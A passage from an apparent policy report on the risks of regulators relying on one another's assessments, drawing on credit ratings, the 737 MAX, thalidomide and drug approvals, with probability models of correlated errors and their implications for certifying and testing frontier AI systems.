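|---|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2010 | Company selling the security | Chance of repayment | A high rating reduced the capital a bank needed |
| PIP's certificate | Manufacturer | Manufacturing system | Opened the whole EU market |
| AI Act certificates | Provider of the AI system | Quality system, documents and sometimes the model | Will open the whole EU market |
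| ISO/IEC 42001 certificates | Company seeking the certificate | How the company manages AI | None by itself |
| Illinois audits | Probably the developer | The developer's safety practices | Compulsory, but not an approval of a model |

The most obvious similarity is that the assessed company pays the assessor. This may cause more trouble with frontier AI than it did with implants, because there are so few developers. A certifier with 500 manufacturers as customers can afford to lose one by refusing a certificate, but an audit firm that specialises in frontier models might have only five possible customers, so losing one would shrink its market by a fifth.

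There may also be few assessors. Many firms can check whether a company has written down its risk procedures, but far fewer can test whether a frontier model will help with a cyberattack, and they need the developer's cooperation to do it. National accreditation doesn't guarantee independent judgments either. If Kenya and Nigeria both accredited the local offices of the same international accounting firm, and its staff used the same checklist in both countries, they would miss the same faults.

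The main difference between AI assessments and credit ratings is that the law relies less on AI assessments. No bank has to sell assets when an AI developer loses an ISO certificate, and Illinois does not treat a clean audit as permission to release a model. A wrong assessment would therefore do less damage by itself. Governments can also test some models with their own staff, as the American and British institutes do, whereas most bank regulators had no alternative to the rating agencies' opinion of each mortgage security.

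This could change, as it did with ratings, which investors had used for decades before the SEC gave them legal force. Schwab and colleagues cite a prediction by Hodes (2026) that voluntary AI commitments will become shared assessments and market expectations that work like regulation. A ministry might first ask AI suppliers for an ISO certificate for convenience, then make it a condition of every contract. Its officials would then have less reason to examine the systems themselves, and suppliers would be buying a licence in McGuire's sense.

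AI systems also change after assessment. PIP switched its gel in secret, but AI developers update their models openly and often, so a certificate issued in March may describe a system that nobody uses by September. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial change, and the developer decides, at least at first, whether a change is substantial. However, a developer that runs its model on its own computers can correct a fault for every user in a day, whereas women with PIP implants needed surgery.

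## What happened when aviation and medicines authorities relied on another's approval?

Aviation and medicines authorities rely mostly on one another rather than on private certifiers. A government agency should find it easier to refuse approval because it doesn't depend on the manufacturer for business. But in the best-known failure of this system, the Boeing 737 MAX, the American agency had left much of its review to the manufacturer's employees. Other authorities accepted the result, and 346 people died in two crashes before authorities grounded the aircraft.

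### How Europe accepted the American certificate

Most aviation authorities don't have enough engineers to examine an airliner from scratch, so they start from the certificate issued by the country where the manufacturer designs it. For Boeing aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues that certificate. The EU's aviation agency, EASA, then "validates" it by reviewing the aircraft again in less depth.

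FAA's *Annex 1 Airworthiness and Environmental Certification*, part of the US–EU agreement, requires each authority to rely "to the maximum extent practicable" on the other side's tests and inspections when validating a design. Later amendments limit the second authority's checks to 25% of the work its own full certification would involve for a complicated design, and to eight working hours for the simplest.

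Those limits may have come too late to affect the MAX, which both agencies approved in March 2017. But EASA was already aiming "to reduce more and more" its involvement in projects the FAA had approved, its director, Patrick Ky, later told the European Parliament, according to The National.

### What the American review missed

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had. It added software called MCAS to keep the aircraft's handling within the rules when its nose was high. MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb, and again after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first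 among the safety issues in its review.

After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS changed from a fairly harmless system for tight turns at high speed into a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speed. Boeing did not consistently update its safety analyses as the design changed, and none of the documents it gave the FAA assessed MCAS as a whole.

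The FAA had let Boeing employees make a high percentage of the approvals on its behalf, and its own engineers knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The description of MCAS was also removed from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assesses training needs didn't fully understand the system either.

EASA did review the aircraft itself, but it concentrated on the features that others had pointed out as new, such as the engines, cockpit displays and electronically controlled spoilers, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021). Nobody had adequately told it that MCAS was new or critical. An authority that does only part of a review has to choose which part, and EASA's choice depended on information from the people who had missed the problem.

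A full European review might not have caught it either. According to AIN's *Ky Warns Max Crisis Could Alter FAA-EASA Relationship* (2019), Ky said in September 2019 that a similar failure would not happen in Europe, because EASA checks everything critical to safety. But he admitted that an agency with 800 staff couldn't examine every software analysis in detail. Boeing had rated unintended MCAS activation "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so a regulator that examined only what the manufacturer rated most dangerous could have missed the problem.

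### Two crashes under two regulators

On 28 October 2018, MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of a Lion Air MAX on its way to Jakarta. The pilots switched off the motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The next morning the same aircraft took off with a different crew, who lost control. All 189 people on board died.

On 7 November the FAA issued emergency instructions for how pilots should respond if this happened. EASA adopted them the same day, and the MAX kept flying.

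On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The left sensor had shown an angle of 74.5 degrees and the right one 15.3. According to the preliminary accident report, this crew also switched off the tail motor but could not regain control. The FAA's instructions had not been enough, and European pilots had been flying under the same instructions.

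Different national regulators supervised the two airlines, but this gave passengers little protection against a design fault, because a regulator can inspect an airline's maintenance and training carefully without learning about software that the manufacturer has barely described.

### Were the groundings copied?

Authorities around the world grounded the MAX within days, and the one that had certified it was among the last large ones to act.

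| March 2019 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Ethiopian Airlines stops flying its remaining MAX aircraft |
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX, and Indonesia follows nine hours later. The FAA tells other countries that the aircraft is still airworthy |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, India, the UK, Ireland, the EU and others ground it. Canada's transport minister calls a grounding premature |
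| 13 March | Canada grounds it, followed by the United States. Brazil, New Zealand and many others also act |
| 14 March | Japan, Russia and others ground it |
| 18 March | All 387 aircraft are out of service |

The crashes alone gave every authority a good reason to act. JATR's chairman put the worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. Suppose the MAX had made 500,000 flights by the second crash. That is a generous estimate, because the fleet had been growing and was making 8,600 flights a week at the end. An aircraft of average safety would have had less than a 2% chance of two or more fatal crashes in that many flights. Any regulator could have worked this out from public information. The two crashes were also similar, since both aircraft were almost new and came down within minutes of take-off.

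The authorities' own explanations are consistent with a common shock. Ireland's regulator, the IAA (2019), cited the "unprecedented loss" of two MAX aircraft in the preceding months. EASA cited technical evidence that the two accidents had similar causes. Flight Safety Foundation's *EASA Suspends 737 MAX Operations* (2019) notes that at least two other authorities also referred to the Lion Air crash.

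The FAA and its European counterparts drew opposite conclusions from the same lack of data. Ireland grounded the MAX because it didn't have enough information from the flight recorder. Britain called its ban "precautionary" for the same reason, as Katz, Jasper and García Pérez (2019) reported. The Europeans wanted reassurance before they let the aircraft fly. The FAA would act only on proof of a danger, and on 11 March it said it had no evidence from the crashes to justify grounding the aircraft.

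Some copying probably happened as well. Each new ban made it harder for the remaining authorities to explain why they were still letting the MAX fly, so fear of blame could have led some of them to ban it. The number of bans overstates the number of separate judgments. Denmark, Bulgaria and Cyprus issued orders on 13 March, a day after EASA suspended the MAX throughout the EU. Canada looks more like a case of learning. Its minister said on 12 March that he would fly on a MAX that day, and banned it the next day after receiving new information about the Ethiopian flight.

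The groundings are therefore weak evidence of herding, since most authorities would probably have acted within the week anyway. But they show how quickly authorities can stop relying on a leader. Other authorities had accepted the FAA's judgment of the MAX for two years, and dozens of them overruled it within three days of the second crash. An informational cascade should reverse quickly like this when strong public evidence arrives.

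### How the MAX returned to service

EASA refused to rely on the FAA again. It insisted on approving all of Boeing's design changes itself, and on examining other critical systems that the agreement had left to the FAA. Ky conceded that the second demand was "not very popular with our American colleagues". About 20 EASA specialists worked on the review, and by September 2019 they had gone through more than 500 documents and actions.

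They found problems beyond MCAS. A fault in one bundle of wires could also have moved the tail without a command, and the original certification should have ruled this out. When EASA's pilots tested failures in Boeing's simulator, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents. EASA also banned the MAX from certain landing approaches that need very precise navigation, because it decided that Boeing had not done enough testing to justify them.

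EASA's review was not completely separate, because it worked with the FAA and with the Canadian and Brazilian authorities. For one failure case, it relied partly on their tests because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to the simulator. EASA disclosed this, so other authorities could tell which result was not entirely its own, and it promised to finish the work later.

The FAA cleared the MAX on 18 November 2020 and EASA on 27 January 2021. China's regulator made its own test flight and accepted Boeing's changes in December 2021, but no Chinese airline carried passengers on the MAX again until January 2023. Relations between China and the United States were poor throughout, so the length of the delay is weak evidence of how thorough the Chinese review was.

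According to AIN's *Dickson* (2021), two members of the US Congress complained that EASA meant to abandon "the established practice of relying on the FAA", and asked whether this violated the agreement. The two agencies still work together. In a news report on Euronext, an FAA official spoke of ensuring "a comfort level between our two authorities" as they neared approval of the MAX 7 and MAX 10.

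### Why the United States largely escaped thalidomide

Sixty years earlier, American regulators had judged thalidomide for themselves and kept it off the US market. A West German company began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and it went on sale in about 46 countries. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other severe defects.

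In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, the US drug regulator, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more. She then read a British medical journal's report of nerve damage in patients taking the drug, and asked whether it might also harm a fetus. Late in 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia linked the drug to birth defects. The company withdrew its American application in March 1962.

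The FDA found 17 children affected by thalidomide in the United States, while West Germany, with less than a third of the population, had thousands. Some of the American mothers had taken samples that the company had given to more than a thousand doctors in the name of research. Doctors discovered the harm by questioning mothers, but the comparison between the two countries made the drug's effect hard to dispute. That comparison was possible only because one large country had not approved the drug.

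Thalidomide is not a clear case of herding, because many of the countries that sold it, including Britain, did not then require a regulator to judge a medicine's safety before it went on sale. Often there was no regulator that could have copied another's decision. Kelsey's success also doesn't mean that a country should always withhold approval that others have given, since a regulator that demands more evidence than others will sometimes keep a good drug from patients.

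### What does agreement between the US and EU prove?

Today the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) nearly always reach the same decision on a new drug. Officials from both agencies compared their decisions on 107 applications between 2014 and 2016. The agencies agreed on 91% at first and on 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for another review, according to Paquet. They still differed on two drugs, corifollitropin alfa and ataluren, which the EMA had approved and the FDA had not, RAPS reported.

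The EMA stresses that the agencies "evaluate applications independently of each other". Agreement between independent reviews is much more reassuring than agreement that results from copying. If each agency makes the right decision 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 90.25% of applications and both wrong on 0.25%. They will therefore agree on 90.5% of applications, and about 0.3% of those shared decisions will be wrong. If the second agency copied the first, they would always agree and would be wrong 5% of the time.

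The real agencies are less independent than this. They have joint working groups, and a company often sends both of them the same trials, so a misleading trial could fool both. They would also agree often if companies mostly applied for drugs that were likely to pass. Their disagreements are therefore better evidence than their agreement that they judge for themselves. They disagreed most often because they reached different conclusions about how well a drug worked. The second most common reason was that they had seen different data, often because the company had applied to the EMA later, when more results had come in.

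The EMA has also disagreed with the FDA on prominent drugs since then. In July 2024 an EMA committee recommended against approving Leqembi, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA had fully approved, and changed its mind only after the companies appealed, according to PharmaVoice.

Agencies that approved cancer drugs after the FDA showed some separate judgment but relied on similarly weak evidence. *FDA first to global follow-on* (Kim, Urushihara and colleagues, 2026) tracked 36 cancer drug approvals that the FDA granted first, on early evidence, between 2019 and 2023. By January 2025 the EMA had approved 28 of them, Australia 20 and Japan 15. Where an agency had not given approval, the company may not have applied. When the EMA relied on the same trials as the FDA, it often used later results or considered a broader group of patients. Of the 39 main trials behind the FDA's approvals, 34 had no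 comparison group, and none used patients' survival as the main measure. The other agencies relied on largely similar trials.

Agencies can also share bad habits without copying one another. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea together granted almost 19% of their approvals in December. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in Asia. Drugs approved just before such dates later had more reports of harmful side effects, which suggests that officials were rushing their reviews to finish in time.

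### How much time does reliance save?

Smaller agencies can save months by using another agency's review. When South Africa's medicines regulator opened in 2018, it inherited a backlog of about 16,000 applications. It began doing shorter reviews when companies supplied a trusted foreign agency's full assessment report, most often the EMA's. Its officials still checked local requirements and made the decision, as the World Health Organization advises.

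Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the impact of reliance on the regulatory performance*, compared these reviews with full ones.

| Median time in days | Shorter review | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| New medicine, from application to approval | 446 | 619 |
| New medicine, manufacturing and quality review | 125 | 284 |
| New medicine, review of clinical evidence | 230 | 329 |
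| Generic medicine, quality and equivalence review | 122 | 272 |

Patients therefore got a new medicine almost six months sooner. Part of the gain came from companies answering questions about a new medicine's quality faster, in 34 days after a shorter review compared with 105 days after a full one. The agency did not assign applications to the two kinds of review at random, and companies that could supply a foreign assessment report may also have had simpler products or better paperwork, which would exaggerate the benefit of reliance. The agency had cleared the whole backlog by December 2022, but it had also hired more staff and improved its systems.

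A more recent pilot tested reliance in several countries for a new use of an existing cancer drug. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* reports that approval came three months sooner on average, a 38% reduction. These figures compare actual approval times with expected ones for a single drug, so they may not apply widely.

### What else comes with a foreign approval?

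A country that relies on a foreign approval also takes on the weaknesses of the evidence behind it. This matters especially in Latin America and the Caribbean, where 13 of 20 regulators rely on others' decisions, according to *Regulatory reliance to approve new medicinal products*.

In *Potential negative impact of reputed regulators' decisions on the approval status*, Durán, Cañás and colleagues (2021) checked which of the EMA's new cancer drugs seven Latin American countries had also approved. They had information on survival for drugs from 2009 to 2013 and on trial quality for drugs from 2014 to 2016. The table adds up their figures for the seven countries, so the 17 drugs in the first row could have received up to 119 approvals.

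| Evidence for the drug | Drugs | Approvals in the seven countries |
|---|---|---|
| No data on overall survival | 17 | 84 of 119 (71%) |
| Data on overall survival | 11 | 63 of 77 (82%) |
| No trial with a low risk of bias | 13 | 67 of 91 (74%) |
| At least one trial with a low risk of bias | 14 | 55 of 98 (56%) |

The seven regulators approved more of the drugs with poor trials than of the better-tested drugs, whereas screening for trial quality should have produced the reverse. However, companies decide where to apply, and Durán and colleagues could not tell how many drugs companies had submitted in each country. A drug without survival data may still help patients. The figures therefore show that these countries' approvals did little to correct for weak evidence, but not that reliance harmed anyone.

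A country that relies on a foreign approval can end up copying the approval without its conditions. Regulators in Europe and the United States sometimes approve a drug early on condition that the company runs further studies. According to *The therapeutic futility paradox*, Ecuador automatically registers drugs that leading foreign agencies have approved, without distinguishing these early approvals from ordinary ones. A cancer patient in Quito may then get a drug that European doctors are still watching closely, though nobody in Ecuador is.

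Withdrawals also spread less reliably than approvals. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* studied drugs that doctors had linked to deaths. In 16 cases, the drug stayed on sale in some countries after others had withdrawn it, and there were significantly fewer withdrawals in Africa and Asia than elsewhere. For example, Norway and Sweden first withdrew the painkiller metamizole in 1974, but other countries kept it, some with new warnings. Experts still disagree about metamizole, so some of those countries may have made a reasonable choice. But a country that automatically accepts foreign approvals may have no rule for acting on foreign withdrawals.

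Aviation authorities took only days to reverse their judgment of the MAX. A crash kills many people at once and is reported everywhere, whereas a drug may harm one patient at a time in hospitals that never compare their cases.

### AI medical devices

Faults in AI medical devices will usually emerge slowly, as they do with drugs. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. Authorities abroad seem mostly to treat them like other devices, so American approval could qualify one for a shortened review in Singapore. There seem to be no published figures on how many AI devices have entered other countries this way, or how well they worked there.

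Britain has been more cautious about AI software than about other devices. In 2024 its regulator proposed a faster route for devices already approved in the United States, Canada or Australia. The route would have excluded software, including AI, that had been approved as equivalent to an older product, which is how most American AI devices reach the market. Without such an exclusion, a British hospital could have used a program because the FDA had found it similar to an earlier one, which might itself have been approved for its similarity to another.

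A regulator that relies on a foreign review also assumes that the product is the same one the foreign agency examined. South Africa's regulator checks this for medicines. AI programs change more often, so a regulator would have to check which version the FDA had reviewed. Even the same version may perform worse in a hospital with different scanners or patients.

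## Does copying concentrate the consequences of a mistake or limit them?

Copying concentrates mistakes, because authorities that rely on one assessment are right or wrong together. Its effect on total harm depends on how the harm arises. If a mistake hurts only the country that makes it, copying leaves the average harm unchanged but makes bad outcomes rarer and larger. If one wrong approval anywhere is enough to hurt everyone, copying can make harm less likely. If one correct refusal is enough to protect everyone, copying removes the chance that another authority catches the mistake.

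### Ten authorities that each err 10% of the time

Suppose ten countries each have an authority that approves 10% of the unsafe AI products it reviews, and a developer submits an unsafe product to all ten. If the authorities review it independently, an average of one approves it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one approves. If nine authorities instead copy the tenth, the average is still one approval, but there is a 10% chance that the product gets into all ten countries and a 90% chance that it gets into none.

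| Countries that wrongly approve | Ten separate reviews | Nine copy the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 90% |
| One | 38.7% | 0% |
| Two or three | 25.1% | 0% |
| Four to nine | 1.3% | 0% |
| All ten | One in ten billion | 10% |

The usual measure of this spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For the number of authorities that err, the variance is:

N · e(1 − e) · [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

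N is the number of authorities and e is the chance that each one errs. Rho (ρ) is the correlation between any two authorities' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The first part, N · e(1 − e), is the variance of the number of errors when they are unrelated. The bracket accounts for shared errors, and it grows with N because each authority has N − 1 others that may err with it.

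With ten authorities and a 10% error rate, the first part of the formula is 10 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9. If the errors are unrelated, the bracket equals 1 and the variance is 0.9. If nine authorities always copy the tenth, the bracket equals 10 and the variance is 9. If all ten adopt the leader's decision on 30% of products and review the rest separately, ρ is 0.3, the variance is 3.3 and the chance that all ten err is 3%.

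Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, makes the same point about political power. He compares a society to an investor who divides her money among managers of uneven ability. If she uses fewer managers, her return is the same on average but varies more.

### Three ways a mistake can do harm

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three ways separate efforts combine into a shared benefit. The efforts can add up. The benefit can also depend on the smallest effort, as when villages each build a section of one sea wall, or only on the largest, as when several teams look for the same vaccine. Protection from unsafe AI can work in all three ways.

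A faulty hospital model harms patients only where hospitals use it, so the total harm is the sum of the harm in each country. On average, one country in ten suffers, with or without copying. A government that cares only about its own citizens has no reason to care whether countries copy, since its citizens face a 10% risk either way. An aid agency would care a great deal, because copying makes it more likely that all ten countries will need help at once.

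Copying reduces the risk when one mistaken approval can affect every country, as with published model weights. Suppose a developer can publish a dangerous model's weights as soon as any one of ten authorities approves, and people everywhere can then download them, including in the countries that refused. If each authority has a 10% chance of approving the model and they all decide independently, the chance of release is 65%. If the other nine all copy the first, the chance is 10%. If one of the nine decides for itself instead, it rises to 19%, and if two do, to 27%. Copying helps only when the first authority refuses, because once it approves, the weights are already public.

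The third case is a service that the developer runs on its own computers and would repair or withdraw everywhere if any authority refused it. One correct refusal then protects all ten countries. Ten separate reviews would almost never all miss the fault, while a single copied review would miss it 10% of the time. But developers don't always behave this way. DeepSeek made several of its changes for South Korea alone.

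### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses the case in which one approval is enough. In its model, several people can each take an action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. They all want the common good, and each person's estimate of the action's value is as likely to be too high as too low. But the action happens if even one person thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. As the group grows, that estimate tends to get further from the truth, even though the average estimate gets closer.

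If each of *N* people has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In one of the paper's examples, the action is harmful enough that each person misjudges it only about 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and would be 82% with ten.

Letting one person decide removes this bias, even if that person is no wiser than the others. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that only the tallest person may act. The group then has one chance to make the mistake instead of ten. So a regulator can have good reason to copy the leader's refusals even if it thinks the leader's judgment is no better than its own. Leaving the matter to national law doesn't help, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone.

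Critics reply that lone action has often done good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, points out that even Bostrom and colleagues concede history doesn't clearly support their advice. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. They answer that people may remember successes better than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a little more of it helped. History is also a poor guide to publishing model weights, because nobody can take them back once they are released.

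*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously. Bostrom and colleagues agree that this works in theory. In their model, a person who knows that others could also act should demand a higher estimated value before acting, and the right threshold nearly doubles when the group grows from two people to four. Regulators could do the same, but each would have to resist pressure from developers at home and know how many others could release the AI model.

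### What about safe products?

Copying has the opposite effect on wrong refusals. Suppose each authority also wrongly refuses 10% of safe products.

| When the product reaches people | Unsafe product, separate reviews | Unsafe product, copying | Safe product, separate reviews | Safe product, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each approval covers one country | One country exposed on average | One country exposed on average | One country goes without on average | One country goes without on average |
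| One approval releases it everywhere | Released 65% of the time | Released 10% of the time | Almost never blocked | Blocked 10% of the time |
| All ten must approve | Almost never released | Released 10% of the time | Blocked 65% of the time | Blocked 10% of the time |

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies this trade-off in organisations by comparing a "polyarchy", in which either of two managers can accept a project alone, with a "hierarchy", in which both must approve it. If each manager is independently wrong 10% of the time, the polyarchy accepts 99% of good projects and 19% of bad ones, while the hierarchy accepts 81% of good projects and 1% of bad ones. Two regulators that copy each other work like a single manager, who accepts 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones.

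A second opinion may matter most for unfamiliar ideas, which Sah suspects people often reject even when they are very good. Two journals rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options before one of them reversed its decision, and the paper became one of the most important in economics. If regulators all copy one refusal, no other regulator independently reviews a product that may be unusual but safe.

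Whether copying is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 models are dangerous and that one approval is enough to publish a model's weights. Separate reviews would release 65 of the dangerous models and block almost none of the safe ones. Copying would release 10 dangerous models and block 990 safe ones. It would therefore prevent 55 dangerous releases but block about 990 more safe models, or 18 for each release prevented. Copying is better if a dangerous release does more than 18 times as much harm as blocking a safe model. That is probably true for weights that could help someone make a pathogen, but it might not be for those of an ordinary chatbot.

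If all ten authorities must approve a model, separate reviews release almost no dangerous models but block about 6,450 safe ones. Copying allows 10 more dangerous releases than separate reviews do, but it blocks about 5,460 fewer safe models, or 546 fewer for each additional dangerous release.

Counting the decisions works better than either rule. According to Sah, a committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which accepting a project is worthwhile on average. Suppose a dangerous release does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a safe model. The ten authorities should then require six approvals, not ten. Among the 10,000 models, they would block about 16 safe ones and would almost certainly release none of the 100 dangerous ones. But this works only if the authorities judge separately and all obey the result.

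### Copying a better leader

A leader is often more accurate than its followers. Suppose it errs 5% of the time and the other nine authorities each err 10% of the time.

| Result for an unsafe product | Ten separate reviews | Nine copy the better leader |
|---|---|---|
| Countries exposed, on average | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| At least one country approves | 63% | 5% |
| All ten approve | One in 20 billion | 5% |
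| Variance | 0.86 | 4.75 |

When harm is local and adds up, copying this leader nearly halves the harm, but the variance is still more than five times as high as with separate reviews.

The variance matters if losses grow faster than the number of errors. One country that has to withdraw a faulty hospital system can borrow staff from its neighbours, but ten countries that withdraw it in the same week can't. The banks that held downgraded mortgage securities had a similar problem when they all needed to sell at once. Suppose the loss equals the square of the number of countries affected, so ten affected countries lose 100 instead of 10. The average loss is then 1.8 with separate reviews and 5 when every country copies the better leader. Copying would be the better choice only if the leader erred less than about 1.7% of the time.

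Sah describes a more severe version of this problem, in which a country's performance collapses once its resources fall below some threshold. One very bad period then does damage that later good decisions can't easily repair.

Losses can also grow more slowly than the number of errors. A developer needs to find the repair for a shared fault only once, and ten countries may notice the fault sooner than one would. If most of the loss comes from finding and repairing faults, ten countries with the same fault may be better off than ten with different faults.

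Concentrating power also gives people more reason to choose the decision-maker carefully. Sah notes that Chinese emperors sometimes supervised civil service examinations themselves. But the abilities a society needs change faster than its methods of selection, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with the abilities it needs. An agency that became the leader by testing chatbots may be a poor judge of AI agents that act on their own.

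### When every country does the same thing

Separate decisions also produce evidence about the product. If ten authorities review an unsafe product separately and at least one approves it, another has almost certainly refused. Researchers can then compare the two countries, as they did with thalidomide in West Germany and the United States. When all ten copy one approval, researchers have no country without the product for comparison.

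A country that refuses a system gives the others a comparison, which matters more when the harm is hard to see. Two similar crashes exposed the problem with the 737 MAX even though no authority had refused to approve it. A hospital model that raised the death rate from 2.0% to 2.2% would be much harder to catch. It would cause 200 extra deaths among 100,000 patients, but a bad flu season could also explain those. Figures from a neighbouring country that had the same flu but not the model would help show which was responsible.

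A comparison can also reveal that a refusal was wrong. Copying still leaves some comparisons. A follower that waits a year before adopting an approval provides one during that year, as do hospitals that choose not to buy the product. These comparisons may be cleaner than those between countries, which differ in many other ways.

### Shared algorithms

Computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that this can make decisions worse overall even if the algorithm is better than each decision-maker's own judgment.

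In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use human evaluators who disagree about the best candidate, the second firm gets its own first choice, which under the paper's assumptions is better on average than the second name on an equally accurate list. Each firm may still do best by using the algorithm whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither used it.

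The loss in such markets is limited if each source of advice is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, under this condition, the best possible arrangement is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when each chooses for itself, however many firms there are. Without the condition, the loss can be unlimited.

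Neither result applies directly to regulators. A firm that hires someone makes her unavailable to its competitor, but one country can approve a drug without stopping another from approving it. If each regulator's mistakes harm only its own country, and the total harm is the sum across countries, ten regulators that copy a more accurate leader make fewer mistakes. The hiring model is still a useful warning that an assessor's individual accuracy doesn't show how well a group will do by relying on that assessor.

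Research on monoculture also raises a concern about who bears the errors, because systems that share components can reject the same people repeatedly (*Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). A patient whose country wrongly refuses a drug may be able to travel to a neighbouring country that allows it. If the neighbouring countries have copied the refusal, she can't, even though the average number of wrong refusals hasn't changed.

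### Who is responsible for a copied mistake?

Copying can let one mistake cause harm in many countries without any authority answering for the total. If ten countries have the same faulty product because of one assessment, each follower can say it relied on a respected authority. The leader can say it reviewed the product only for its own population and that the followers remained responsible for their own decisions. Both may be right. After the PIP breast implant scandal, courts took eight years to work out what the certifier owed to women in other countries.

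This also weakens the leader's reasons to be careful. Suppose a wrong approval costs each of ten countries €100 million, and the leader could spend €20 million on extra tests that would cut its chance of approving an unsafe product from 10% to 5%. The tests would save the ten countries €50 million on average, but the leader's own country would save only €5 million, so the leader has no financial reason to do them. No single follower would pay for the tests either, since each would also save only €5 million.

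However, a mistake can be easier to trace when it comes from a single authority. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators knew which agency had certified the aircraft and could examine how that agency had worked. Investigating separate failures by ten agencies might have taken ten inquiries. But tracing a mistake to a foreign agency doesn't give the victims a way to hold that agency to account.

Joint testing can also make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied three joint tests published by the international network of AI safety institutes. In the third, Kenya designed new tasks about fraud and phishing, and its staff are listed as co-authors of the report. But the report credits the lead with running those tasks, and the scoring used tools built elsewhere. A government in that position could share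 the blame for a result it had no way to check.

### Were the authorities ever independent?

A sceptic could reply that ten separate reviews are not really independent, because the authorities all read the same developer's evidence. If that evidence is misleading, they will make the same mistake whether they copy or not.

Much of the evidence from AI supports this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that most outside evaluators get only the access that ordinary users have, and depend on companies' goodwill for anything more. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most have not seen developers' live internal systems. Governments share tools even when they test together. In all three joint exercises that Adan and colleagues studied, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Automated scoring in the third exercise was least reliable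 for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so an institute that relied on it could have missed the same failures as the lead institute.

Using a different AI system to check the work may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. When models get a question about Colombian law wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may make this worse, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. These studies used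 exam and forecasting questions rather than safety reviews, but regulators that let AI read developers' files could have the same problem.

The objection is therefore partly right. Suppose that for 5% of unsafe products, the developer's evidence misleads every authority. If each authority separately errs on about 5.3% of the rest, its total error rate is still 10%.

| Result for an unsafe product | Fully independent reviews | Separate reviews of shared evidence | Nine copy the tenth |
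|---|---|---|---|
| At least one authority errs | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| All ten err | Almost never | 5% | 10% |
| Variance | 0.9 | 4.7 | 9 |

Much of the risk that all ten authorities fail together comes from relying on the same evidence from the developer, and it exists even if none of them copies another. Copying doubles that risk, because the others then repeat the leader's mistakes as well as the developer's.

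Reviewers sometimes reach different conclusions from the same evidence, as the American and European drug agencies have. Authorities can also find new evidence, as South Korea's privacy regulator did when it discovered where DeepSeek was sending users' prompts. In the joint tests, some institutes ran models themselves, and Australia's did so independently in two of the three exercises.

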